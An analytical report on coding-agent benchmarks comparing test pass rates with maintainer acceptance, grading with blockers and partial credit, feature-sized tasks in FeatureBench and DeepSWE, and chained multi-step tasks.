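Reviewers could give three main reasons for asking for changes: the patch did not fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Complaints about function mean that the tests missed something, but the tests were never meant to check quality.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model gets right half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

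| Model | Patches that passed | Task length judged by tests | Task length judged by maintainers | Main change in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more patches accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Hardly more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet, but many more that fell short only on quality |
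| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mostly better quality than Opus 4 |

The individual task-length estimates are rough because they extrapolate beyond the data, since most SWE-bench Verified tasks take people less than an hour. METR is more confident in the overall difference, which is a factor of six or seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

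GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by only two patches on the tests, so a team choosing by pass rate would have no reason to prefer either. The maintainers, however, saw a clear difference in quality.

The evidence that acceptance by maintainers is rising more slowly than test scores is weak. After the adjustment, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

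Even if the difference of 9.6 points is real, it wouldn't mean that passing patches are getting worse. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, the gap between them would have grown by about 12 points a year because more patches were passing.

### One attempt, with no reply to the reviewer

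The agents had a single attempt at each patch. A human contributor normally revises the code after review and resubmits it, and the human patches in the study had presumably been revised this way before the projects merged them. METR therefore doesn't treat the results as a limit on what agents can do. It also expects better prompting to address many of the complaints about quality.

The review was also somewhat artificial. Projects usually run automated tests and style checks on every pull request, but these no longer worked on such old versions of the code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The maintainers also had to judge changes that addressed old issues in code their projects had long since moved past. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

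METR had found a larger problem the year before, though in a smaller comparison. In *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's own staff reviewed some of the patches and found that none could be merged without changes. Their reasons included poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

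Those tasks were much bigger. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the March study, so reviewers had far more code to object to. The earlier reviewers also counted inadequate tests against the agent, while the March reviewers ignored them. The zero comes from only 18 tasks and one model, so it is not a reliable estimate, but it does suggest that the March results could overstate how often maintainers would accept agents' patches for larger tasks.

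### Does half as many merges mean half as useful?

It is tempting to conclude from the March study that agents are half as useful as their pass rates suggest. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Maintainers would refuse about half of the patches that pass the tests.
2. The same is true of other projects and of the agents that people use now.
3. A patch that a maintainer refuses is worth nothing.
4. A patch that a maintainer accepts is worth as much as one from a colleague, and checking it costs nothing extra.
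5. So an agent is worth half of what its pass rate suggests.

The study supports the first premise for three Python projects and one scaffold, but its data don't cover the second. For internal tools, many companies have looser standards than scikit-learn, and some have stricter ones. Models have also improved a lot since September 2025, though better benchmark results don't mean they can reliably do an employee's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for its staff. Hong didn't test pull requests, so the results can't be used to update METR's merge rate.

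The third premise makes agents look worse than they are, because a maintainer who dislikes a variable name can ask for a new one and the agent will change it in a minute. But not all rejected patches were that close. By METR's figures, reviewers rated the patches for about 34% of tasks as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, compared with 23% that they accepted outright. If every accepted patch also met the 80% mark, patches that met it but were rejected account for about a third of the 35-point raw gap. The other rejected patches needed more work or had failed in some basic way.

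The fourth premise makes agents look better than they are, because somebody has to read the patches. A user who doesn't have the hidden tests also has to read the patches that would have failed those tests.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these two premises matter. A developer needs 60 minutes to write a fix and 15 minutes to review an agent's attempt. If the attempt is acceptable with probability $q$, and the developer starts from scratch whenever it isn't, the expected time is

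$$15 + (1-q)\times 60$$

With $q$ at one in three, close to METR's adjusted rate, the expected time is 55 minutes, a saving of 8%. At the raw rate of 23%, it is 61 minutes, so using the agent takes longer than working without it. If the developer can instead repair a rejected patch in 20 minutes, the expected time at one in three falls to 28 minutes. This saves more than half the time, over six times the saving in the first case, with the same merge rate.

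In an experiment that METR published in 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. To measure usefulness properly, METR would compare the total time people and agents take to get a patch merged, including every round of review.

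### Putting the maintainer's judgment in the grader

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is too slow for a benchmark that has to test each new model. FrontierCode instead has maintainers write down their standards in advance. For the first version, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

They divided the grading criteria into blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and less important ones such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Some criteria are ordinary tests, and Lu and colleagues added several other kinds of check:

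- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug.
- It limits which files the patch may touch and how much it may change.
- A language model compares the code with a written description of what the maintainer wants.
- On complex tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This could rescue a correct patch for the pylint task whose helper function had a different name.

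Each author also tried to cheat the grader with a bad solution and to trip it up with a good but unusual one.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps the scoring rule but has 43% more blockers. Its reference patches change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a reported bug also exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should fix both.

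The repair team for SWE-Bench Pro treated a similar practice, testing for something the request doesn't state, as a defect. Cognition argues that a good developer could infer its requirements from the request and the code, but nobody could infer an arbitrary function name. The distinction is reasonable and matches how people assign work to each other, but a fair score then depends on maintainers correctly judging what an outsider should have worked out.

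| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

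Kimi K3 solves at least 96% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where a patch only has to pass tests, and scores 17.7% here. Stricter grading can't explain all of that difference, because the tasks are different too. It can't explain all of the drops between the two versions of FrontierCode either, since Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together.

These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria. The share of patches that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. By the benchmark's own standard, maintainers would accept at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts.

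The scaffold may also differ between models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the scaffolds used for that version. Each model's result comes from the reasoning effort that scored best, and picking the best of several noisy results raises a score slightly. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* can serve as an outside check, since it uses the testing firm's own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

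### Partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but gives credit for unfinished work. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 tasks for codebases they know, mostly on top of recent public code, and never published the solutions. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference patch changes 471 lines.

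Each task has a list of weighted criteria, almost all of them automatic checks of how the code behaves. The score is normally $\sum_i w_i c_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $c_i$ is how well the patch meets it. Failing a blocker caps the score at a level set for the task, such as 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched, and failing one reduces the score to zero.

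On a task where failing a blocker caps the score at 60%, a patch that earns 85% of the weight but fails one blocker would get 60%, whereas its score under FrontierCode would be zero.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | Tasks with full credit on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
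| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The share of acceptable patches is far below 67.3%. Only about a quarter of Claude Opus 5.5's runs met every criterion. Maintainers would probably accept somewhat more than that, since some of the missed criteria must be minor, but the published figures don't show how many more.

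Partial credit makes the weaker models easier to compare. If only perfect runs counted, four of them would score between 1% and 4%, but the average scores show Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Removing the blockers and gates would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score by only 3.7 points and leave the ranking unchanged. They lower the strongest models' scores the most, because a patch that would have scored badly anyway has few points to deduct.

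The order of the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is uncertain because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points. GPT-6 Astra is more consistent. It got full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a user who wants a single dependable attempt might well prefer it.

The scores don't show how often models succeed at everyday work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks to be difficult for current models. The researchers also repeated any run that hit the 1,000-turn limit or the output limit instead of scoring it. This affected 55 Gemini runs and 27 Claude Opus 5.5 runs, and probably helped both models a little.

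Vrdoljak and colleagues compare their results with those on DeepSWE, a benchmark that grades original tasks as pass or fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all score between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, but their scores span 35 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, scaffolds and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grading. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scores far below Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, which makes it more likely that the pass-or-fail scores miss a real difference.

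A written list of criteria holds every patch to the same standard, which METR's reviewers could not do, but that standard is still mostly one engineer's. A senior engineer checked each ExpertCrowd-SWE task, and 35 tasks include alternative solutions that the grader has to accept, but Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet had an independent judge audit the verdicts on agents' patches. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged, so a second expert could easily disagree with some of these graders too. Having other engineers attempt the same tasks would show how far below 100% a competent person scores.

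## From small fixes to whole features

Most of the evidence so far comes from SWE-bench tasks, which are small. In METR's maintainer study, the human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, so even a perfect score on SWE-bench wouldn't show that an agent can build a whole feature. Zhou and colleagues designed FeatureBench to test that. In their results from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified but only 11.0% of FeatureBench.

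Part of this gap probably comes from agents' inability to do complex work, but the two benchmarks also differ in how much information they give the agent and how many tests a patch has to pass.

### Measures of size

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference patch | 32.8 | 790.2 |
| Files changed | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions changed | 3 | 29.2 |
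| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 62.7 |
| All tests | 120.8 | 302.0 |

The FeatureBench column covers the tasks that extend an existing repository, which make up most of the benchmark.

The 790 lines overstate how much code an agent has to write. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) found in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* that 33.8% of the lines in FeatureBench's reference patches are comments or documentation, which leaves roughly 520 lines of code. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved a FeatureBench task, its patch also tended to change fewer files and functions than the reference patch. It may have found simpler solutions, or the tests may not have covered everything the original code did.

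The time a person would need to complete a task is a more direct measure of its size, but someone has to estimate it. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and 9% more than an hour. FeatureBench's task records don't include time estimates.

A large task can also be well specified. A FeatureBench request lists the functions to write, with their names, locations, inputs and outputs. An agent working on SWE-bench gets a bug report and has to find the faulty code itself. In that respect, FeatureBench is easier.

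Two patches of the same length can also differ in how far they spread through a project. Shayanfar and colleagues measure this with

$$H=\frac{s_1\log(1/s_1)+\dots+s_n\log(1/s_n)}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of changed files and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the shares of the changed lines that fall in each file. A patch that changes two files equally scores 1, one with a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and a patch to a single file counts as 0. Six other measures include how many of the project's folders the patch reaches, how many other modules import the changed ones, and how often recent commits touched the same files.

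Shayanfar and colleagues applied these measures to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, which six agents attempted. Each agent's successes tended to involve fewer parts of the project and code that less of the project depended on. Of the seven measures, $H$ had the strongest link to success. The researchers pooled the benchmarks for this analysis, so other differences between the benchmarks may explain some of the link.

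### How FeatureBench makes a task

SWE-bench starts from a change that a developer submitted. Developers often build a feature over several pull requests, which are hard to match up afterwards, so FeatureBench starts from the finished feature and removes it. The steps are:

1. **Run the tests.** A person writes the installation commands for a repository, which takes about three minutes. Software then builds a container, runs the project's test files and keeps the ones that pass completely. Each of these can become a task, since one test file usually covers one feature.
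2. **Trace the functions.** While the tests run, Python's tracing tool records which functions call which others. The result is a map of the code that each test file depends on.
3. **Identify the feature.** A language model reads the chosen test file and separates the functions under test from those that only help to run it.
4. **Choose what to protect.** The software picks up to five test files for other features. Their tests become the pass-to-pass tests.
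5. **Remove the feature.** Starting from the functions under test, the software follows the map and deletes the code it reaches, except for anything that the protected tests used. It stops when nothing is left to follow or when it reaches a limit of 3,000 to 5,000 lines.
6. **Verify the result.** The protected tests must still pass and the feature's own tests must now fail. Putting the code back must make everything pass again.
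7. **Write the request.** The software assembles it from the removed functions' names, inputs, outputs and documentation. A language model fills in any missing documentation.

For example, a plotting library might have a `heatmap` function that calls `choose_colours` and `draw_axes`. If the tests for bar charts also call `draw_axes`, the software deletes `heatmap` and `choose_colours` but keeps `draw_axes`. The agent then has to rebuild heat maps without breaking bar charts.

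The model in step 3 makes mistakes. Experts checked 605 import statements and found 158 that brought in the code under test. The published error rates imply that the model identified about 141 of these and wrongly added about 33 helpers. Missing part of a feature may make the task easier, and the agent may have to rebuild any helper the model adds.

Step 6 is also less strict in practice than it sounds. The published settings for one repository accept a task as long as fewer than 30% of the feature's tests still pass after the removal. If any do still pass, an agent might get partial credit without writing any code.

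This process produced 3,825 environments from 24 Python projects. Zhou and colleagues kept the 200 tasks that required more than 100 lines of code, had at least ten fail-to-pass tests, and had a test file first committed after May 2022. The published percentages imply that 166 of these tasks extend a repository and 34 require the agent to build the feature with no surrounding code.

### The results, then and since

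| Model | Scaffold | Resolved, all 200 tasks | Test pass share, all 200 tasks | Resolved, 30-task Lite set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Codex | 12.5% | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 11.0% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 10.5% | 45.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | OpenHands | 5.5% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 5.0% | 32.4% | 10.0% |
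| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenHands | 4.5% | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | OpenHands | 3.5% | 24.6% | 6.7% |

Models score low on FeatureBench even in projects that SWE-bench also uses, so unfamiliar projects can't explain the low scores. On FeatureBench tasks from the eight shared repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2% in OpenHands, and the other three models tested there resolved none. Zhou and colleagues compare this with Claude's 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, although that score also includes projects that FeatureBench doesn't use, such as Django. By Willison's count, 250 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from the eight shared projects. Even if Claude solved every task from the other projects, it must have solved at least 122 of those 250 (49%) to reach 74.4% overall.

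These figures are now out of date. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues added newer models to their leaderboard, but only on the Lite set. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 14 of the 30 tasks (46.7%) in OpenHands, compared with 6 each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. GPT-5.5 resolved 8. The 95% Wilson interval for Opus 4.7's pass rate is 30% to 64%, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The Lite set also seems to be easier than the full benchmark. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on both in five scaffolds, and it resolved 20% to 30% of the Lite tasks but only 9% to 14% of the full benchmark's 200. Claude Opus 4.7 would probably score well below 46.7% on the full set. The official leaderboard's May update predates the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

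Any high score here could partly reflect copying, because the agents had internet access and the code they had to write was already public. The request lists forbidden web addresses, and a published script searches the logs for signs that the agent read an installed copy of the project. The script looks for a few specific phrases and commands, such as `cat`, so it might miss an agent that opened the file another way.

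### How many tests a patch has to pass

A FeatureBench patch must pass every test, and it is tested against about seven times as many fail-to-pass tests as the average SWE-bench patch. If each test passes independently with probability $q$, the chance of passing all $n$ tests is $q^n$.

| Chance of passing each test | 1 test | 9 tests | 63 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 53% |
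| 95% | 95% | 63% | 4% |

An agent that gets 99% of the details right would resolve 91% of tasks with nine tests and 53% of tasks with 63 tests. The contrast with a typical SWE-bench task is even greater, because 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

The same arithmetic applies to faults in the tests. If each test had a 1% chance of checking something the request doesn't mention, 47% of tasks with 63 tests would contain at least one such test. FeatureBench's long requests should make such tests less common. But Zhou and colleagues overstate their method when they say it guarantees that a correct solution will pass, because the hidden tests were written for one particular implementation.

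Real test results are far from independent: tests for the same feature tend to pass or fail together, because one missing function can break all of them. If Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 45.5% chance of passing each of 63 tests, it would essentially never have resolved a task, but it resolved 21 in OpenHands. The table therefore exaggerates how much the number of tests matters.

The published averages suggest that strict grading can explain only part of the gap. The 21 resolved tasks account for 10.5 points of Claude's 45.5% test pass share. The other 35 points come from the 179 unresolved tasks, on which it passed an average of only 39% of the tests. If a near miss means passing at least 90% of a task's tests, at most 77 of the unresolved tasks could be near misses, because that many would use up nearly all of the 35 points. Counting them as resolved would raise the score to 49%, still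 25 points below Claude's result on SWE-bench Verified.

On tasks from `packaging`, a Python library, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 93.5% of the fail-to-pass tests but resolved none of the tasks, which averaged 294 tests each. On scikit-learn it passed 84% and also resolved none. A developer could probably have finished some of those patches quickly.

Zhou and colleagues found that even with partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on tasks that needed more code, passing a smaller share of the tests. But size is far from the only factor. GPT-5.1-Codex passed only 23% of the tests on setuptools, where the reference patch changes 3,283 lines, and only 14% on Optuna, where the patch changes 104.

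### Showing the tests and hiding the interface

In two experiments on the Lite set, Zhou and colleagues changed what the agent could see. They gave it the hidden tests in one, and removed the function signatures and import paths from the request in the other.

| What the agent received | Gemini 3 Pro resolved | GPT-5.1-Codex resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The normal request | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| The request without the interface | 3.3% | 16.7% |
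| The request and the tests | 60.0% | 63.3% |

When the models could see the tests, Gemini solved 18 tasks instead of 3, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 instead of 6. The amount of code and the number of files stayed the same, so neither can have been what stopped the models on most of these tasks.

The tests could have helped by supplying details that the request may leave out and by letting the agent find its mistakes before it submits. They also make it possible to write code that handles only the tested cases. A second set of hidden tests would show how often the agent wrote such code.

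Vague requests don't seem to be the main problem. After a senior engineer revised all 30 requests by hand, GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task and Gemini solved the same number as before. Still, someone reading a request may not notice that it omits a detail that one of 63 tests checks.

Agents can write their own tests, but these are a poor substitute so far. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured how well four agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, write checks for 30 FeatureBench features from specifications. The agents scored 45% to 63% for faithfulness to the specifications.

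Wang and colleagues built self-checking into a scaffold. Their agent splits the request into smaller requirements and identifies the functions each one involves. It then writes checks that those functions exist, connect properly and behave as intended, and revises its code until the checks pass. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the full set, the share of tests passed was 49.9%, compared with 43.4% for mini-SWE-agent, but the agent resolved only 28 tasks instead of 25. On a separately reported selection of 100 tasks, it resolved 17, fewer than mini-SWE-agent's 24. These gains are all much smaller than the effect of showing agents the real tests.

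Hiding the interface had a much smaller effect. Gemini solved two fewer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex one fewer. These differences could be due to chance, although Zhou and colleagues call the decline marked. Surprisingly, the scores didn't fall to zero, even though the hidden tests call functions by name. The agents presumably worked out the names from code that still used them, or remembered them from training.

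### The errors agents made

Zhou and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4.5's failures by type of Python error. The most common was `NameError`, which occurs when code uses an undefined name, such as a function the agent failed to import. They attribute this to difficulty in keeping track of code across many files.

`TypeError` and `AttributeError` were also common. They often appeared when the agent guessed how a function or object in another file worked instead of opening the file. Among the remaining failures, the most common was `AssertionError`, which means the code ran but gave the wrong result.

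Many of the errors in the first three groups look avoidable. Python reports an undefined name as soon as it runs the line that uses it, so an agent that ran its new code would often have seen the problem. This fits the experiment with visible tests, where running them would have exposed these errors. A missing import is also a small mistake compared with a wrong design.

Gemini 3 Pro often failed because it used tools incorrectly. In one Astropy task, it tried to open a file using an argument called `path`, but the tool required `file_path`. Zhou and colleagues say that most of the failures they examined were of this kind. But the model solved 60% of the Lite tasks when it could see the tests and 10% when it couldn't, so trouble with tools can't fully explain the lower score.

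### Extending code or starting from scratch

For the 34 from-scratch tasks, FeatureBench removes the whole repository and leaves the agent with only the request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these tasks are substantially harder because the agent has no surrounding code to guide it.

| Model and scaffold | Resolved: extending | Resolved: from scratch | Test pass share: extending | Test pass share: from scratch |
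|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 11.4% | 5.9% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, OpenHands | 4.8% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 4.2% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, OpenHands | 3.6% | 2.9% | 22.4% | 35.2% |

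Each agent solved only one to three of the 34 from-scratch tasks, so even GPT-5.1-Codex's eight-point drop could be chance. The weaker models, however, passed more of the tests when they started from scratch. Having to fit new code to existing code may have confused them, or the from-scratch tasks may have been easier in other ways.

Extending a repository in FeatureBench also differs from ordinary development because the missing feature used to be there. The rest of the project is already built to work with it, so the reference patches consist almost entirely of added lines. A developer adding a new feature often has to rework existing code first. In the data from Shayanfar and colleagues, changes that mixed additions and deletions made up a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

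### Larger changes in other benchmarks

DeepSWE, from the startup Datacurve, has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages. (The DeepSWE model in the experiment on repeated runs is unrelated.) According to Epoch AI, the authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' own code. They also hand-wrote a grading program for each task that checks what the code does without requiring a particular implementation. Agents have no internet access and get four runs per task. Running out of time counts as a failure.

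When DeepSWE launched, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve revised the grading in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* collects scores on the new version up to November.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
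| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | Datacurve |

With 113 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of up to about four points, so the differences among the top five are weak evidence for ranking them. Datacurve and Google used mini-SWE-agent, while LLM Reference doesn't name Meta's or Anthropic's scaffold. For Datacurve's own runs, LLM Reference lists each model's best result across reasoning settings, which may be why GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score slightly higher here than in the comparison with ExpertCrowd-SWE.

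GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks in DeepSWE's first version but 27% of those in FeatureBench Lite. Both benchmarks use substantial tasks and hidden tests, so a general inability to make large changes doesn't explain the lower score well. The tasks and scaffolds differ, and DeepSWE's graders may also accept a wider range of solutions than tests that came with the original code.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Compass*, compare kinds of work within one benchmark. It has 2,000 tasks in ten languages, which change 4.7 files on average, and covers eight kinds of work. Four of these use the same pass-or-fail measure:

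| Model in SWE-agent | New feature | Extending a feature | Fixing a bug | Restructuring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 32.1% | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 17.9% | 25.4% | 20.3% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.7% | 21.0% | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.2% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |

These are 2025 models, so the pass rates are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. In all 15 pairings of model and scaffold, agents did better at extending a feature than at building a new one. But in 6 of the pairings, the agent solved a larger share of the new features than of the bugs, so new features were not consistently harder.

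Bug fixes can also be hard. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only about 24% of the bugs in SWE-Compass. The two tests used different scaffolds, languages and projects, and Xu and colleagues also filtered their tasks by difficulty. A team that wants to predict how well an agent will do on the team's own work should compare the size and spread of the changes, because a label such as "bug fix" covers too wide a range.

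Xu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 classify 600 failed runs from each of three models, including itself. It attributed 30% to 34% of the failures to misunderstanding the request, 29% to 42% to solutions that were incomplete or broke something else, and only 5% to 8% to missing technical knowledge. A model's classification of its own failures is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with FeatureBench, where agents could write most of the code once they had the tests to show what was missing.

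### What current agents can build

The best agents now solve more than three-quarters of DeepSWE, which is about as high as the top score of 76.8% in Willison's early-2026 chart of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between small fixes and larger changes has therefore mostly closed for separate, clearly described tasks whose graders accept different solutions. Ten agents in *FeatureArc* (2026) also completed the first stage of a new feature in 62.7% of cases.

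The gap remains where a patch has to get many details right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.7% on FeatureBench Lite in May, and newer models may well do better. But Claude Opus 5.5, a late-2026 model, met every criterion in only about a quarter of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose tasks also call for large changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 even larger tasks, with up to 20 hours for each, including a rewrite of the version-control program git in another programming language. It scores each task from 0 to 100% instead of pass or fail.

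## Work that builds on the agent's own earlier code

Even a 20-hour task usually ends when the grader tests the code, and nobody has to work on that code afterwards. Real software keeps changing, so a design that suits one request can get in the way of the next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass the first tests as easily as one that keeps them in a single replaceable part, but the scattered rules can make the later languages harder to add.

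A chained task tests whether an agent can build on its own earlier code. It consists of several requests on one codebase, and the agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one. Each step is one whole request with its own tests, and may take hundreds of turns.

### Sixty-nine chains of requests

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 chained tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, with a median of 8. About half of the tasks start from an existing open-source project, and the rest from an empty or skeleton folder.

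| Kind of work | Tasks | Example | Runs that solved the task, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 18 | Speed up one group of encryption functions per step | 15.0% |
| Moving old code to newer tools | 13 | Take a web application from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 13.9% |
| Adding features | 18 | Build a Tor client that follows 12 releases | 5.1% |
| Following a changing standard | 20 | Write a Lua interpreter, then update it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5 | 2.9% |

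The steps are large. In the task of building a PHP interpreter, the reference solution to the first step alone has about 37,000 lines of C. The agent gets two to four hours per step, and a timer shows how much time is left. The grader gives credit for a step only if every check passes, and most graders also retest behaviour from earlier steps. In the speed tasks, the agent's code must also run faster than the reference solution.

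A run continues after a failed step, and the agent can repair its earlier work. In a task that follows 14 versions of Ethereum's rules, 3 of 36 runs passed the thirteenth step and 6 passed the last, so at least three runs recovered from a failure. But a run solves the task only if it passes every step when that step is graded, so later repairs don't make up for a failed step.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task.

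| Model | Steps passed | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
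| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. Some of these may contain a faulty test, which is more likely when a task has many steps. If 1% of steps had a test that rejects correct work, about 8% of eight-step tasks would be impossible to solve. Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent faulty tests by using official test suites where they could and having experienced engineers review every task twice.

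### Why 18.5% is higher than it looks

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing every step, whatever had happened before, its chance of solving an eight-step task would be

$$0.568^8 \approx 1.1\%$$

Averaging over the actual lengths of the 69 tasks gives about 2%. The model solved 18.5%, so its passes must be concentrated in certain runs.

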